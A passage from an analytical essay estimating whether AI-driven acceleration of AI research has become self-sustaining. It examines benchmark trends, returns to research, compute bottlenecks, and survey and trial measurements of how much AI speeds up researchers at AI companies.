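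That record is strong evidence that AI can do original research. An AI skilled at mathematical research could also help invent better training methods, so the count makes strong feedback more plausible. But the count doesn't measure that feedback, and there are several reasons why the number of theorems could rise sharply without AI research speeding up.

The number of solved problems can jump without further progress in AI, because a single model can work through a backlog. Suppose a company builds a model that can solve a tenth of the known open problems, then stops improving it. The count would still jump as people put the model to work. OpenAI's October release was something like this. Leech and colleagues report that the company had posed about 4,000 problems, and very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost that much, the batch would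 have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. A large AI company could have posed twice as many problems or spread the results over a year, and the curve would have looked quite different.

The backlog can also run out. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argues that people are now using up good open problems like a non-renewable resource. Anyone can invent a new problem, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but few of these would teach mathematicians much. If good problems become scarce, the count will fall even if AI keeps getting better at mathematics.

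AI research also has different bottlenecks from mathematics. Checking a proof often takes little compute, while testing a new training method may require a large and expensive run. And proving most theorems does nothing to improve the next model, so it doesn't contribute to a self-improvement loop.

### Other causes of a bend

More computing power could make capabilities rise faster even if AI does none of the research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only as companies use more chips for experiments. The model includes no AI labour, yet it fits the steady growth in time horizons from 2019 to 2025. It implies that halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's spending projections, AI would reach a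 one-month horizon at 50 percent success in 2033 instead of 2029. A flatter curve might therefore only mean that companies' computing power is growing more slowly.

However, compute doesn't explain the 2024 bend well. *METR Time Horizons* points out that horizons went from growing about threefold a year to about tenfold, without a matching rise in the growth of compute costs. A better candidate is the move to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for good results. Companies had been spending little on this, so they could increase that spending very quickly for a while. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argues that this would produce only a temporary acceleration, and says that the ECI bend came at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers real help.

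Reasoning models also use more computing power for each answer, which can often raise their scores. Epoch AI can't separate this effect from that of reinforcement learning, because both took off within the same few months. The distinction matters little for whether the loop has closed, since people could have made both changes without much help from AI.

Companies may also have improved most at the kinds of tasks that benchmarks cover. The three measures that sped up in Epoch AI's analysis rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, which provides rewards for training. WeirdML V2, the one measure that didn't speed up, allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that companies haven't focused on. The ECI and the time horizon share this bias, so their agreement about 2024 is weaker confirmation than it looks.

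Finally, public progress can appear to speed up because companies release models more often. Suppose a company's internal models improve at a steady pace. If it releases one a year, its best public model is on average six months behind its best internal one. If it switches to a release every two months, the average delay falls to one month, and public measures show an extra five months of progress during the changeover. Epoch AI corrected for this in several ways and still found the 2024 acceleration, so release schedules probably weren't the main cause.

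These explanations are even harder to separate when the evidence is a single new model. Claude Mythos Preview looked well ahead of trend on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI in spring 2026. Todd considered whether AI help with research was responsible, but thought a fluke or an unusually large training run was more likely. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was much bigger.

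### Acceleration on which scale?

Whether progress is accelerating also depends on the units. Imagine that the time horizon doubles every year, and that each doubling lets AI handle half of the tasks in some job that were previously too long for it:

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| Doublings so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
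| Share of the job's tasks within reach | 50% | 75% | 88% | 94% | 97% |

All three rows describe the same models. Their progress is speeding up when measured in hours, steady when measured in doublings, and slowing down when measured by the share of the job.

Ho and colleagues found that a model's time horizon is roughly an exponential function of its ECI score, so a straight line on a chart of ECI scores becomes an exponential curve on a chart of time horizons. People who cite the first chart as evidence of steady progress may therefore agree about what happened with people who cite the second as evidence of runaway progress.

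The most useful scale for studying the loop is one where equal steps mean equal percentage gains in effective compute, because loop gain concerns percentage growth. The ECI may be fairly close to such a scale. Ho and colleagues found that, among models built with the same recipe, capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so each extra point took about the same multiple of compute. However, they had enough data for only three model families, all made by Meta, and the multiple varied a lot between them. If each point now takes a larger multiple than it used to, effective compute could be accelerating even while the ECI rises in a straight line.

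### What to make of a bend, or of no bend

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how well their method would detect an acceleration. With realistic noise, it usually detected a sudden doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also gave a false alarm in 38 percent of simulations with no acceleration. Even if the method detected every real acceleration, an alarm would therefore multiply the odds of an acceleration by only about 2.6. Someone who initially put the chance at one in five should raise it to about two in five, and would still have to work out whether the loop was the cause.

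An acceleration after AI had begun doing much of the research would be better evidence of a closed loop than the one in 2024, particularly if it appeared across many kinds of task while spending on chips and on each answer grew no faster than before. Outsiders can check reasonably well whether an acceleration appears across many kinds of task, but they know much less about the spending, especially on experiments inside companies.

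The absence of a bend in the trend is good evidence against a sudden, lasting doubling in how fast released models improved between late 2024 and mid-2026. A gradual change is harder to rule out, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its method needs work to detect accelerations that have no single starting point. Public scores also don't cover models that companies have built but not released.

The straight ECI line makes it unlikely that a loop with a gain well above 1 had already been running across the industry for a year or more. The line is compatible with no feedback, and also with strong feedback that rising difficulty has been cancelling out. To tell these apart, we would need to know how quickly AI research is getting harder.

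## How fast is AI research getting harder?

Economists estimate how fast research is getting harder by comparing how quickly a technology improves with how quickly the effort spent on it grows. In the Jones equation, the return to research is λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort. A low return means difficulty is rising fast. Loop gain is this return multiplied by φ, AI's contribution to research effort, so good measurements of both the return and φ would show whether feedback is strong even when progress looks steady.

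Efficiency can keep growing at a constant percentage rate only if extra effort exactly offsets extra difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues show that, in that case, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. These growth rates are logarithmic, so if efficiency triples in a year while effort grows ninefold, effort has tripled twice for one tripling of efficiency, and the return is 0.5.

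The formula gives wrong answers when growth isn't steady. Suppose the true return is 1, with effort and efficiency both tripling every year, and companies suddenly start increasing effort ninefold a year. The speed of progress depends on the current level of effort, so at first efficiency still triples and the formula gives 0.5, even though research isn't getting harder any faster than before. New estimates may already have this problem. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were recently advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

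The approach comes from Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, whose *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) studied the whole US economy and particular industries. The paper found a return of about 0.32 for the whole economy, according to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*. At that return, research effort has to grow almost ninefold each time productivity doubles to keep growth steady. Epoch AI's own replication gave 0.25, which would require a sixteenfold increase.

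Some technologies have much higher returns. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, puts the historical return for computer hardware at about 7, though this may be an overestimate. A return of 7 means that the cost of computing halved seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. But a return above 1 leads to self-sustaining acceleration only if the technology also does enough of its own research. People did most of the research on chips, and better chips added only a little to their effort, so hardware progress didn't accelerate in this way.

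### Evidence from software

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers test every proposed change by having versions of the program play each other. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, whose work Epoch AI summarises, had a record of how much each update raised the engine's rating. They also knew how much extra computing time raises the rating, so they could convert each gain into an equivalent amount of computing. They measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran.

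This gave a return of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is just over one standard error away, so the true return could easily be above it. Epoch AI calls the result weak evidence against an explosion, if AI research is anything like improving a chess engine.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years, so each estimate rests on a single data point. They measured effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers, then used Bayesian methods to estimate which returns were plausible. The central estimates, as Forethought lists them, were 1.1 for linear programming (a kind of optimisation problem), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. None of the four is significantly above 1. For computer vision, the 90 percent range runs from 0.8 to 2.4.

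Counting authors also misses ideas that come from other fields. For example, language models use "residual connections", which researchers developed for image recognition. The fields also don't all measure the same kind of efficiency. The computer vision figure measures the compute needed for training, while the reinforcement learning figure measures the amount of data needed.

Eth and Davidson adjust these figures. They think the return could be up to twice as high once better post-training is included, and perhaps twice as high again after allowing for abilities that earlier models lacked altogether, so their best guess is between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, because past progress may have depended on having more chips every year. These adjustments are reasonable guesses, but they are as large as the disagreement they are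 meant to settle.

One of their examples shows how much the estimated return depends on how effort is measured. Across computer science, algorithms for large problems have improved at a median rate of 28 percent a year. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the US grew by roughly 7 percent a year, which implies a return of 4. But most programmers don't invent algorithms, so growth in their numbers may be a poor measure of research effort. Eth and Davidson advise treating this estimate with particular caution.

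In a newer estimate based on language models, Tadepalli separates the return for efficiency from the return for capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do. Both returns must be above 1 for an explosion, because the slower of the two eventually sets the pace. Tadepalli estimates a capability return of 3.45 (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and an efficiency return of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52).

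An explosion occurred in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. The model leaves out bottlenecks in compute for training and experiments, so the true chance may be lower. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

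### How fast are algorithms improving?

Published estimates of efficiency growth differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that pretraining algorithms improve threefold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated 3.5-fold a year for the whole process of building a model, and Ho estimated tenfold in 2026. If research effort triples every year, these figures imply returns to research effort of 1, 1.1 and 2.1. Tripling efficiency requires tripling effort at a return of 1, but only raising it by about 70 percent at a return of 2.1.

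The estimates vary so much partly because nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers usually work out how much better models have become, subtract the improvement they expect from larger training runs, and attribute the rest to algorithms. Any error in estimating training compute therefore causes an error in the efficiency estimate, and companies have published little about training compute since 2024.

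There may be no single rate of algorithmic progress. Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that pretraining algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. On their account, many new methods help much more when a training run uses a lot of compute.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of the problem, in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 until the company gets more compute. If real algorithms worked this way, efficiency could grow quickly as long as training runs kept getting bigger, but AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would make no progress.

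Chan and colleagues also suspect that existing estimates of the return are too high. Compute and software improved together, so some of the gains that researchers credit to software may have depended on extra chips. However, people may have invented methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have them. If chips became scarce, they might look for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do.

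These estimates also cover only training efficiency, or how little compute it takes to train a model. The number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on inference efficiency, or how little compute a finished model needs to do its work. Eth and Davidson assume that both kinds of efficiency double about every six months, but Chan and colleagues say it is unknown whether research yields similar returns for the two.

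### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Relying on a return estimated from the past also assumes that AI labour can keep growing without matching growth in chips. Whether this works depends on whether labour can substitute for compute, as tractors do for farm workers, or whether the two are complements, like pilots and planes. An airline with no spare planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots.

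Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine whether compute can substitute for researchers. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which companies raise compute per employee when the relative price of compute falls by 1 percent. Compute and researchers are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

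Whitfill and Wu's basic estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. When they instead measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

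The two versions disagree because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. In the basic version, compute got cheaper and companies bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their costs, as we would expect if compute and labor are substitutes. In the other version, training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so each frontier experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments, which suggests they couldn't easily do without them.

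Neither result is very reliable. There are only 27 data points, one for each company in each year, and several inputs are rough guesses. For example, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always one-third of training compute, which makes the number of frontier experiments in their data constant by construction. A later estimate by Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, suggests that experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent. An error in the assumed ratio wouldn't affect the results much if the true ratio was constant, but it could badly distort them, especially the frontier version, if the true ratio changed over time.

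The basic version uses better data, but Whitfill and Wu point out that accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the basic version were correct.

If labour and compute are complements and the stock of chips is fixed, the loop can run away only if ideas become easier to find as research advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. In an intermediate case, extra labour always helps, but only in proportion to its share of research costs. If people and AI workers account for a third of those costs and chips for the rest, the return that matters for automation is a third of the usual estimate. Even an estimate of 2 would then give a return of about 0.67, well short of the threshold.

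Forethought suggests some ways around the bottleneck. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and AI researchers might design better experiments or abandon bad ones sooner. But small experiments help only if their results predict what will happen in large ones. There is some evidence that they can, since OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. If AI became better than people at this kind of extrapolation, researchers could learn more with the same chips.

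AI labour may also run into diminishing returns faster than human labour. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which an AI agent worked on the nanoGPT speedrun. The agent found some improvements cheaply, but its progress roughly levelled off once it had spent a few thousand dollars, while people's returns declined much more slowly. This was a single run on one narrow task, but it suggests that a return measured on human researchers may not apply to AI ones.

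### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues combine the available figures into a rough test of whether the loop is already sustaining itself. They set the return to research at 1, because efficiency, staff and chips have each been growing about threefold a year. Nobody outside the companies knows how research spending is split between staff and chips, but the split doesn't matter much if both grow at the same rate.

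They also need to know how much efficiency adds to capability. Comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, they find that the ECI rises by 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute (2.7 is roughly e, the base of natural logarithms). Tripling efficiency therefore adds about 7 points.

From these two figures, they calculate that the acceleration can sustain itself only if one more ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. An extra point takes roughly 15 percent more efficiency, and at a return of 1, maintaining the pace of progress after that takes roughly 15 percent more research effort, which the better model has to supply. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15 percent more productive.

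The observed growth in productivity is about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that AI multiplies their productivity by about 4, which is about 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points. The resulting loop gain is just under 0.6, well short of the threshold.

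Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, thinks the loop is weaker still. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he writes that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a gain between 0.1 and 0.2. With a gain of 0.6, it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Naam draws on the same model as Cunningham and colleagues, so the gap probably comes from the numbers put into it. The table below shows how much the gain changes with those numbers, assuming that outside inputs triple every year.

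| Efficiency growth per year | Return to research | Gain if uplift is 4 | Gain if uplift is 2 | Gain if an uplift of 4 affects a third of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 3-fold | 1 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 1.18 | 0.59 | 0.39 |

Allowing for the cost of chips is one simple way to reach Naam's range. Cunningham and colleagues say the uplift of 4 is very likely an overestimate and applies to people's work, which is only part of what research requires. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has the same weight in research as a whole, making people four times as productive raises research effort by only about 60 percent, and the gain falls to 0.19.

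The table also contains a gain above 1. If algorithms improve tenfold a year and the uplift of 4 is correct, the same calculation implies that the acceleration is already sustaining itself. There is some reason to doubt this combination, because if efficiency grew tenfold a year while training compute grew four- to fivefold, the ECI should have risen by about 25 points a year, but it rose by 14. However, the growth of training compute since 2024 is uncertain, and the figure of 6.5 points may not hold for newer models.

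The 9 percent figure is also an average over more than a year, and uplift probably didn't rise evenly. If it had stayed near 1 for the first eight points and then quadrupled over the last eight, the recent increase would be 19 percent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that each extra point is becoming more valuable, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Naam also admits he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

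### When AI labour is missing from the figures

These calculations are partly circular, because they leave out AI's share of research effort, which is part of what we are trying to measure.

If staff, chips and efficiency have all been tripling every year, and AI was already helping as much as the 9 percent figure implies, then total research effort grew about 5.6-fold a year, not threefold. Counting AI labour lowers the return to research from 1 to 0.64 and the loop gain from 0.56 to 0.36. Leaving it out therefore makes the loop look closer to sustaining itself than it is.

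The same correction brings the highest gain in the table down from 1.18 to 0.54. It always gives a gain below 1, however much AI contributes, because steady growth rules out anything higher. So an estimate above 1 from a period of steady growth is a sign that something is missing from the data or that difficulty has changed.

Cunningham and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using an estimate of efficiency growth from 2024, when AI was doing little of the research. Whitfill and Wu likewise assume that AI contributed no research labour before 2025. They consider this assumption very defensible up to 2023 and borderline for 2024, and their results were similar when they left out 2024.

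But older data can't show whether research has become harder since then, and AI labour is too large to ignore in newer data. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. To include this AI labour in a measure of research effort, Cunningham and colleagues would need to know its share of the company's research spending, which no company publishes. If that share averaged 2 percent over those six months, and staff and other compute kept growing at their usual rate, OpenAI's research effort grew about 1.9-fold. If it averaged 10 percent, effort grew 2.6-fold.

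A dollar spent on a better model may buy more useful research than a dollar spent on its predecessor, and even a perfect record of spending would not show the difference. Separating rising difficulty from feedback therefore requires directly measuring how much AI adds to its users' work.

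## How much does AI speed up the people who build it?

Published estimates of uplift at Anthropic in 2026 run from a little under 2 to about 12. AI got better during the year, which explains some of that range, but people were also measuring different things: how much code a team writes, how fast its members feel they are working, or how much more their work is worth. Loop gain depends on the last of these, which is the hardest to observe.

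### Code and agent time

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says AI writes 80 percent of his company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code*.

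The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much it speeds up engineers. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time and AI now does all of it instantly, the engineer finishes the same mix of work only twice as fast. AI also makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before. For that reason, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code.

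OpenAI has published more about how much its researchers use AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices, and agents put in 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. By October those figures had reached $2,400 and 5.7, according to a second OpenAI study reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). These figures, like the 100-fold rise in the share of research compute spent on internal coding, measure how much AI the company uses, so agents' work on a bad idea raises them as much as the same amount of work on a good one.

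Success rates are more informative. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. But researchers changed which tasks they delegated. If they stopped giving agents the tasks they usually fail, the success rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI had far more compute by then.

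Anthropic measures the share of research and development work that Claude "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The Rundown AI reports that this share, weighted by human working time, rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. If people saved all the time this work would have taken them, the uplift from it would be about 1.35, not counting Claude's help with other work. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

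### From eight times the code to an uplift

Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) tried to work out how much more research Anthropic's staff were doing from the eightfold rise in code, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions. The simplest version treats research as a mix of coding and other work, such as thinking, writing and planning experiments. If people spent a fraction β of their time coding before AI, and the amount of code has risen by a factor M while other work hasn't changed, then uplift U is:

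U = M^β

(This β is different from the one in the Jones equation.) If researchers used to spend half their time coding, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. If they were complements, we might expect a much lower uplift. Kwa found that the assumption hardly matters:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
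|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

Uplift is close to 2.83 whether code and other work are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, researchers respond to faster coding by moving their time to other tasks. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI made each hour of coding vastly more productive, which would also free up a lot of time. If they are substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour can produce the same amount of code.

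This is partly a mathematical coincidence. Near an elasticity of 1, the effect of changing the elasticity is proportional to:

−ln M + (ln M)²/2

That expression is zero when M is e², or about 7.39. Kwa points out that Anthropic's figure of 8 is close to this, so the elasticity matters little here, though it would matter a great deal if code output had risen 30-fold.

The coincidence doesn't support the other assumptions. Kwa chose a coding share of 50 percent because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable. A share of 30 percent would give an uplift of 1.87, and 70 percent would give 4.29.

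AI may also use more lines of code to do the same job. Developers in a 2025 METR trial wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing by Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold rise in code to 4.4-fold. If AI also helps less with high-stakes code than with low-stakes code, uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

Some of the new code may be barely useful, such as a web page showing the dependencies between a project's tasks. Kwa still thinks that coding agents alone probably more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done, with a central estimate of 2.5 times. Help with other work would raise that figure. For example, if AI also made everything except coding 1.3 times faster, an estimate of 2.83 would become 3.22.

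### Can AI choose the next experiment?

Faster coding would matter less if people still had to make every important research decision. Anthropic tested whether Claude could make such decisions, using 129 moments from research sessions in early 2026. At each one, a researcher had taken a wrong turn, for example while investigating why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic gave Claude models the session up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's idea was better. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, won 51 percent of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

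Anthropic had picked moments when the human choice was weak. At 127 other moments, when the human choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Suppose Mythos Preview wins 64 percent of the time against weak choices and 20 percent against strong ones. It would then win most comparisons overall only if more than two-thirds of the human choices were weak. Its suggestions could still be useful, since researchers can ignore the bad ones, but the test doesn't measure how much time the suggestions save.

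OpenAI's researchers seem to have a similar impression. In interviews that The Rundown AI describes, they criticised agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Claude does much better when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact multiple, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code is.

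A more open-ended experiment tested whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

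OpenAI also assesses whether each new model could contribute to AI self-improvement. In July 2026 it concluded that no GPT-5.6 model reached its "High" threshold (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). Two months later, it announced that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. The threshold and the "intern" label don't measure how much AI speeds up OpenAI's researchers.

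### Felt speed and measured speed

The easiest way to get a number is to ask the researchers. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one straightforward reading of that figure, which is that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff got no help from AI but could work four hours for every hour they work now.

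That is a very strong claim, and Anthropic says the true uplift was probably somewhat lower. According to a LessWrong post by wunan, an earlier Anthropic system card gave a median uplift factor of 2 and a mean above 3 for heavy users. Others on the post doubted the figures. The surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each covered fewer than 20 people.

People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent, but the developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

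That slowdown is probably out of date, because the tools have improved. METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the returning developers and 4 percent less for the newcomers, though both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers even those results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. If AI made half of a developer's tasks ten times faster and had no effect on the rest, and the developer submitted only the rest, the trial would find no speed-up.

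Some developers in METR's trial also ran agents in the background while doing something else, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some people who most wanted to use AI. METR thinks the true speed-up was likely higher than the trial's estimate.

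Researchers can use transcripts of people's work with AI to estimate the speedup without asking anyone to work without it. METR (2026) used an AI model to read 5,305 sessions by seven of its technical staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. Epoch AI made similar estimates from the public record of changes to Codex. It found that on a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI.

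A task that AI finishes ten times faster may not have been worth doing. For example, an interactive dashboard that would have taken days to build by hand counts as a large gain in speed, but it may do little for the project. To separate speed from value, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median reported gain in speed was threefold, but the median reported gain in value was only 1.4-fold to twofold, depending on how METR worded the question.

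Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that informal self-reports of uplift from Anthropic had risen to about 12 by November 2026. OpenAI instead surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If the alternative is working without agents, this implies that 60 people with agents are worth about 100 without them, an uplift of 1.67. The gap between 1.67 and 12 is probably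 too large to reflect a real difference between the two companies.

### From uplift to overall progress

Cotra, who works at METR, asks how much AI would have to speed up its developers to double the pace of progress. An outside assessment had just found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing 1.9 times as fast as before, and that AI was the likely reason.

Progress in effective compute comes from better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four and compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which is three times as fast as before. If algorithms had contributed two units and compute one, doubling the total to six would require five units from algorithms, which is 2.5 times as fast. Cotra also estimates a speedup of 2.5 to 3 times, widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the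 acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally in finding better algorithms, so the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.5 × compute^0.5. With the same compute, labour must become four times as productive to double algorithmic progress, and nine times as productive to triple it. Doubling overall progress would therefore require labour to become four to nine times as productive.

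Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, according to Kwa. These exponents are elasticities, and the table shows how the answer changes with the one for labour:

| Exponent for labour | Research speed-up from an uplift of 2.83 | Research speed-up from an uplift of 10 | Uplift needed to double research speed | Uplift needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
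| 1/3 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 8 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

With Greenblatt's exponents, Cotra's range of 4 to 9 becomes roughly 3.5 to 7.4. If labour's exponent is only a third, close to its estimated share of the cost of training models, the range is 8 to 27.

The system card for Mythos Preview describes AI's effect on the overall pace of progress as "well short of" a doubling, yet Kwa's basic model gives an uplift of 2.83. Kwa uses Greenblatt's exponents to explain why these need not conflict: an uplift of 2.83 would make research only 1.77 times as fast. If algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally to progress, Cotra's first step reduces the overall effect further, to about 1.4. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an even lower figure in a February 2026 interview, putting the total speed-up from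 coding models at 15 to 20 percent. If he meant research speed, that would take an uplift of only about 1.3 to 1.4.

If labour and compute are complements, there may also be a limit to how much extra labour can speed up research. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a tenfold uplift in labour makes research 1.8 times as fast, and even unlimited labour can't make it more than twice as fast. Labour alone then couldn't produce the 2.5- to 3-fold speed-up in algorithms that a doubling of overall progress seems to need. The spending data from AI companies are too weak to rule this case out.

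Cotra adds that keeping up a faster pace takes more and more uplift because research gets harder. Suppose efficiency used to triple every year, the return to research is 1, and AI then doubles the speed of algorithmic progress. Efficiency now grows ninefold a year, so research effort must grow ninefold as well. People and chips supply threefold growth, and AI has to supply the remaining factor of three. Since labour's exponent is 0.5, uplift must grow ninefold every year. An uplift of 4 is enough on the first day, but the laboratory needs about 8 after four months and 36 after a year.

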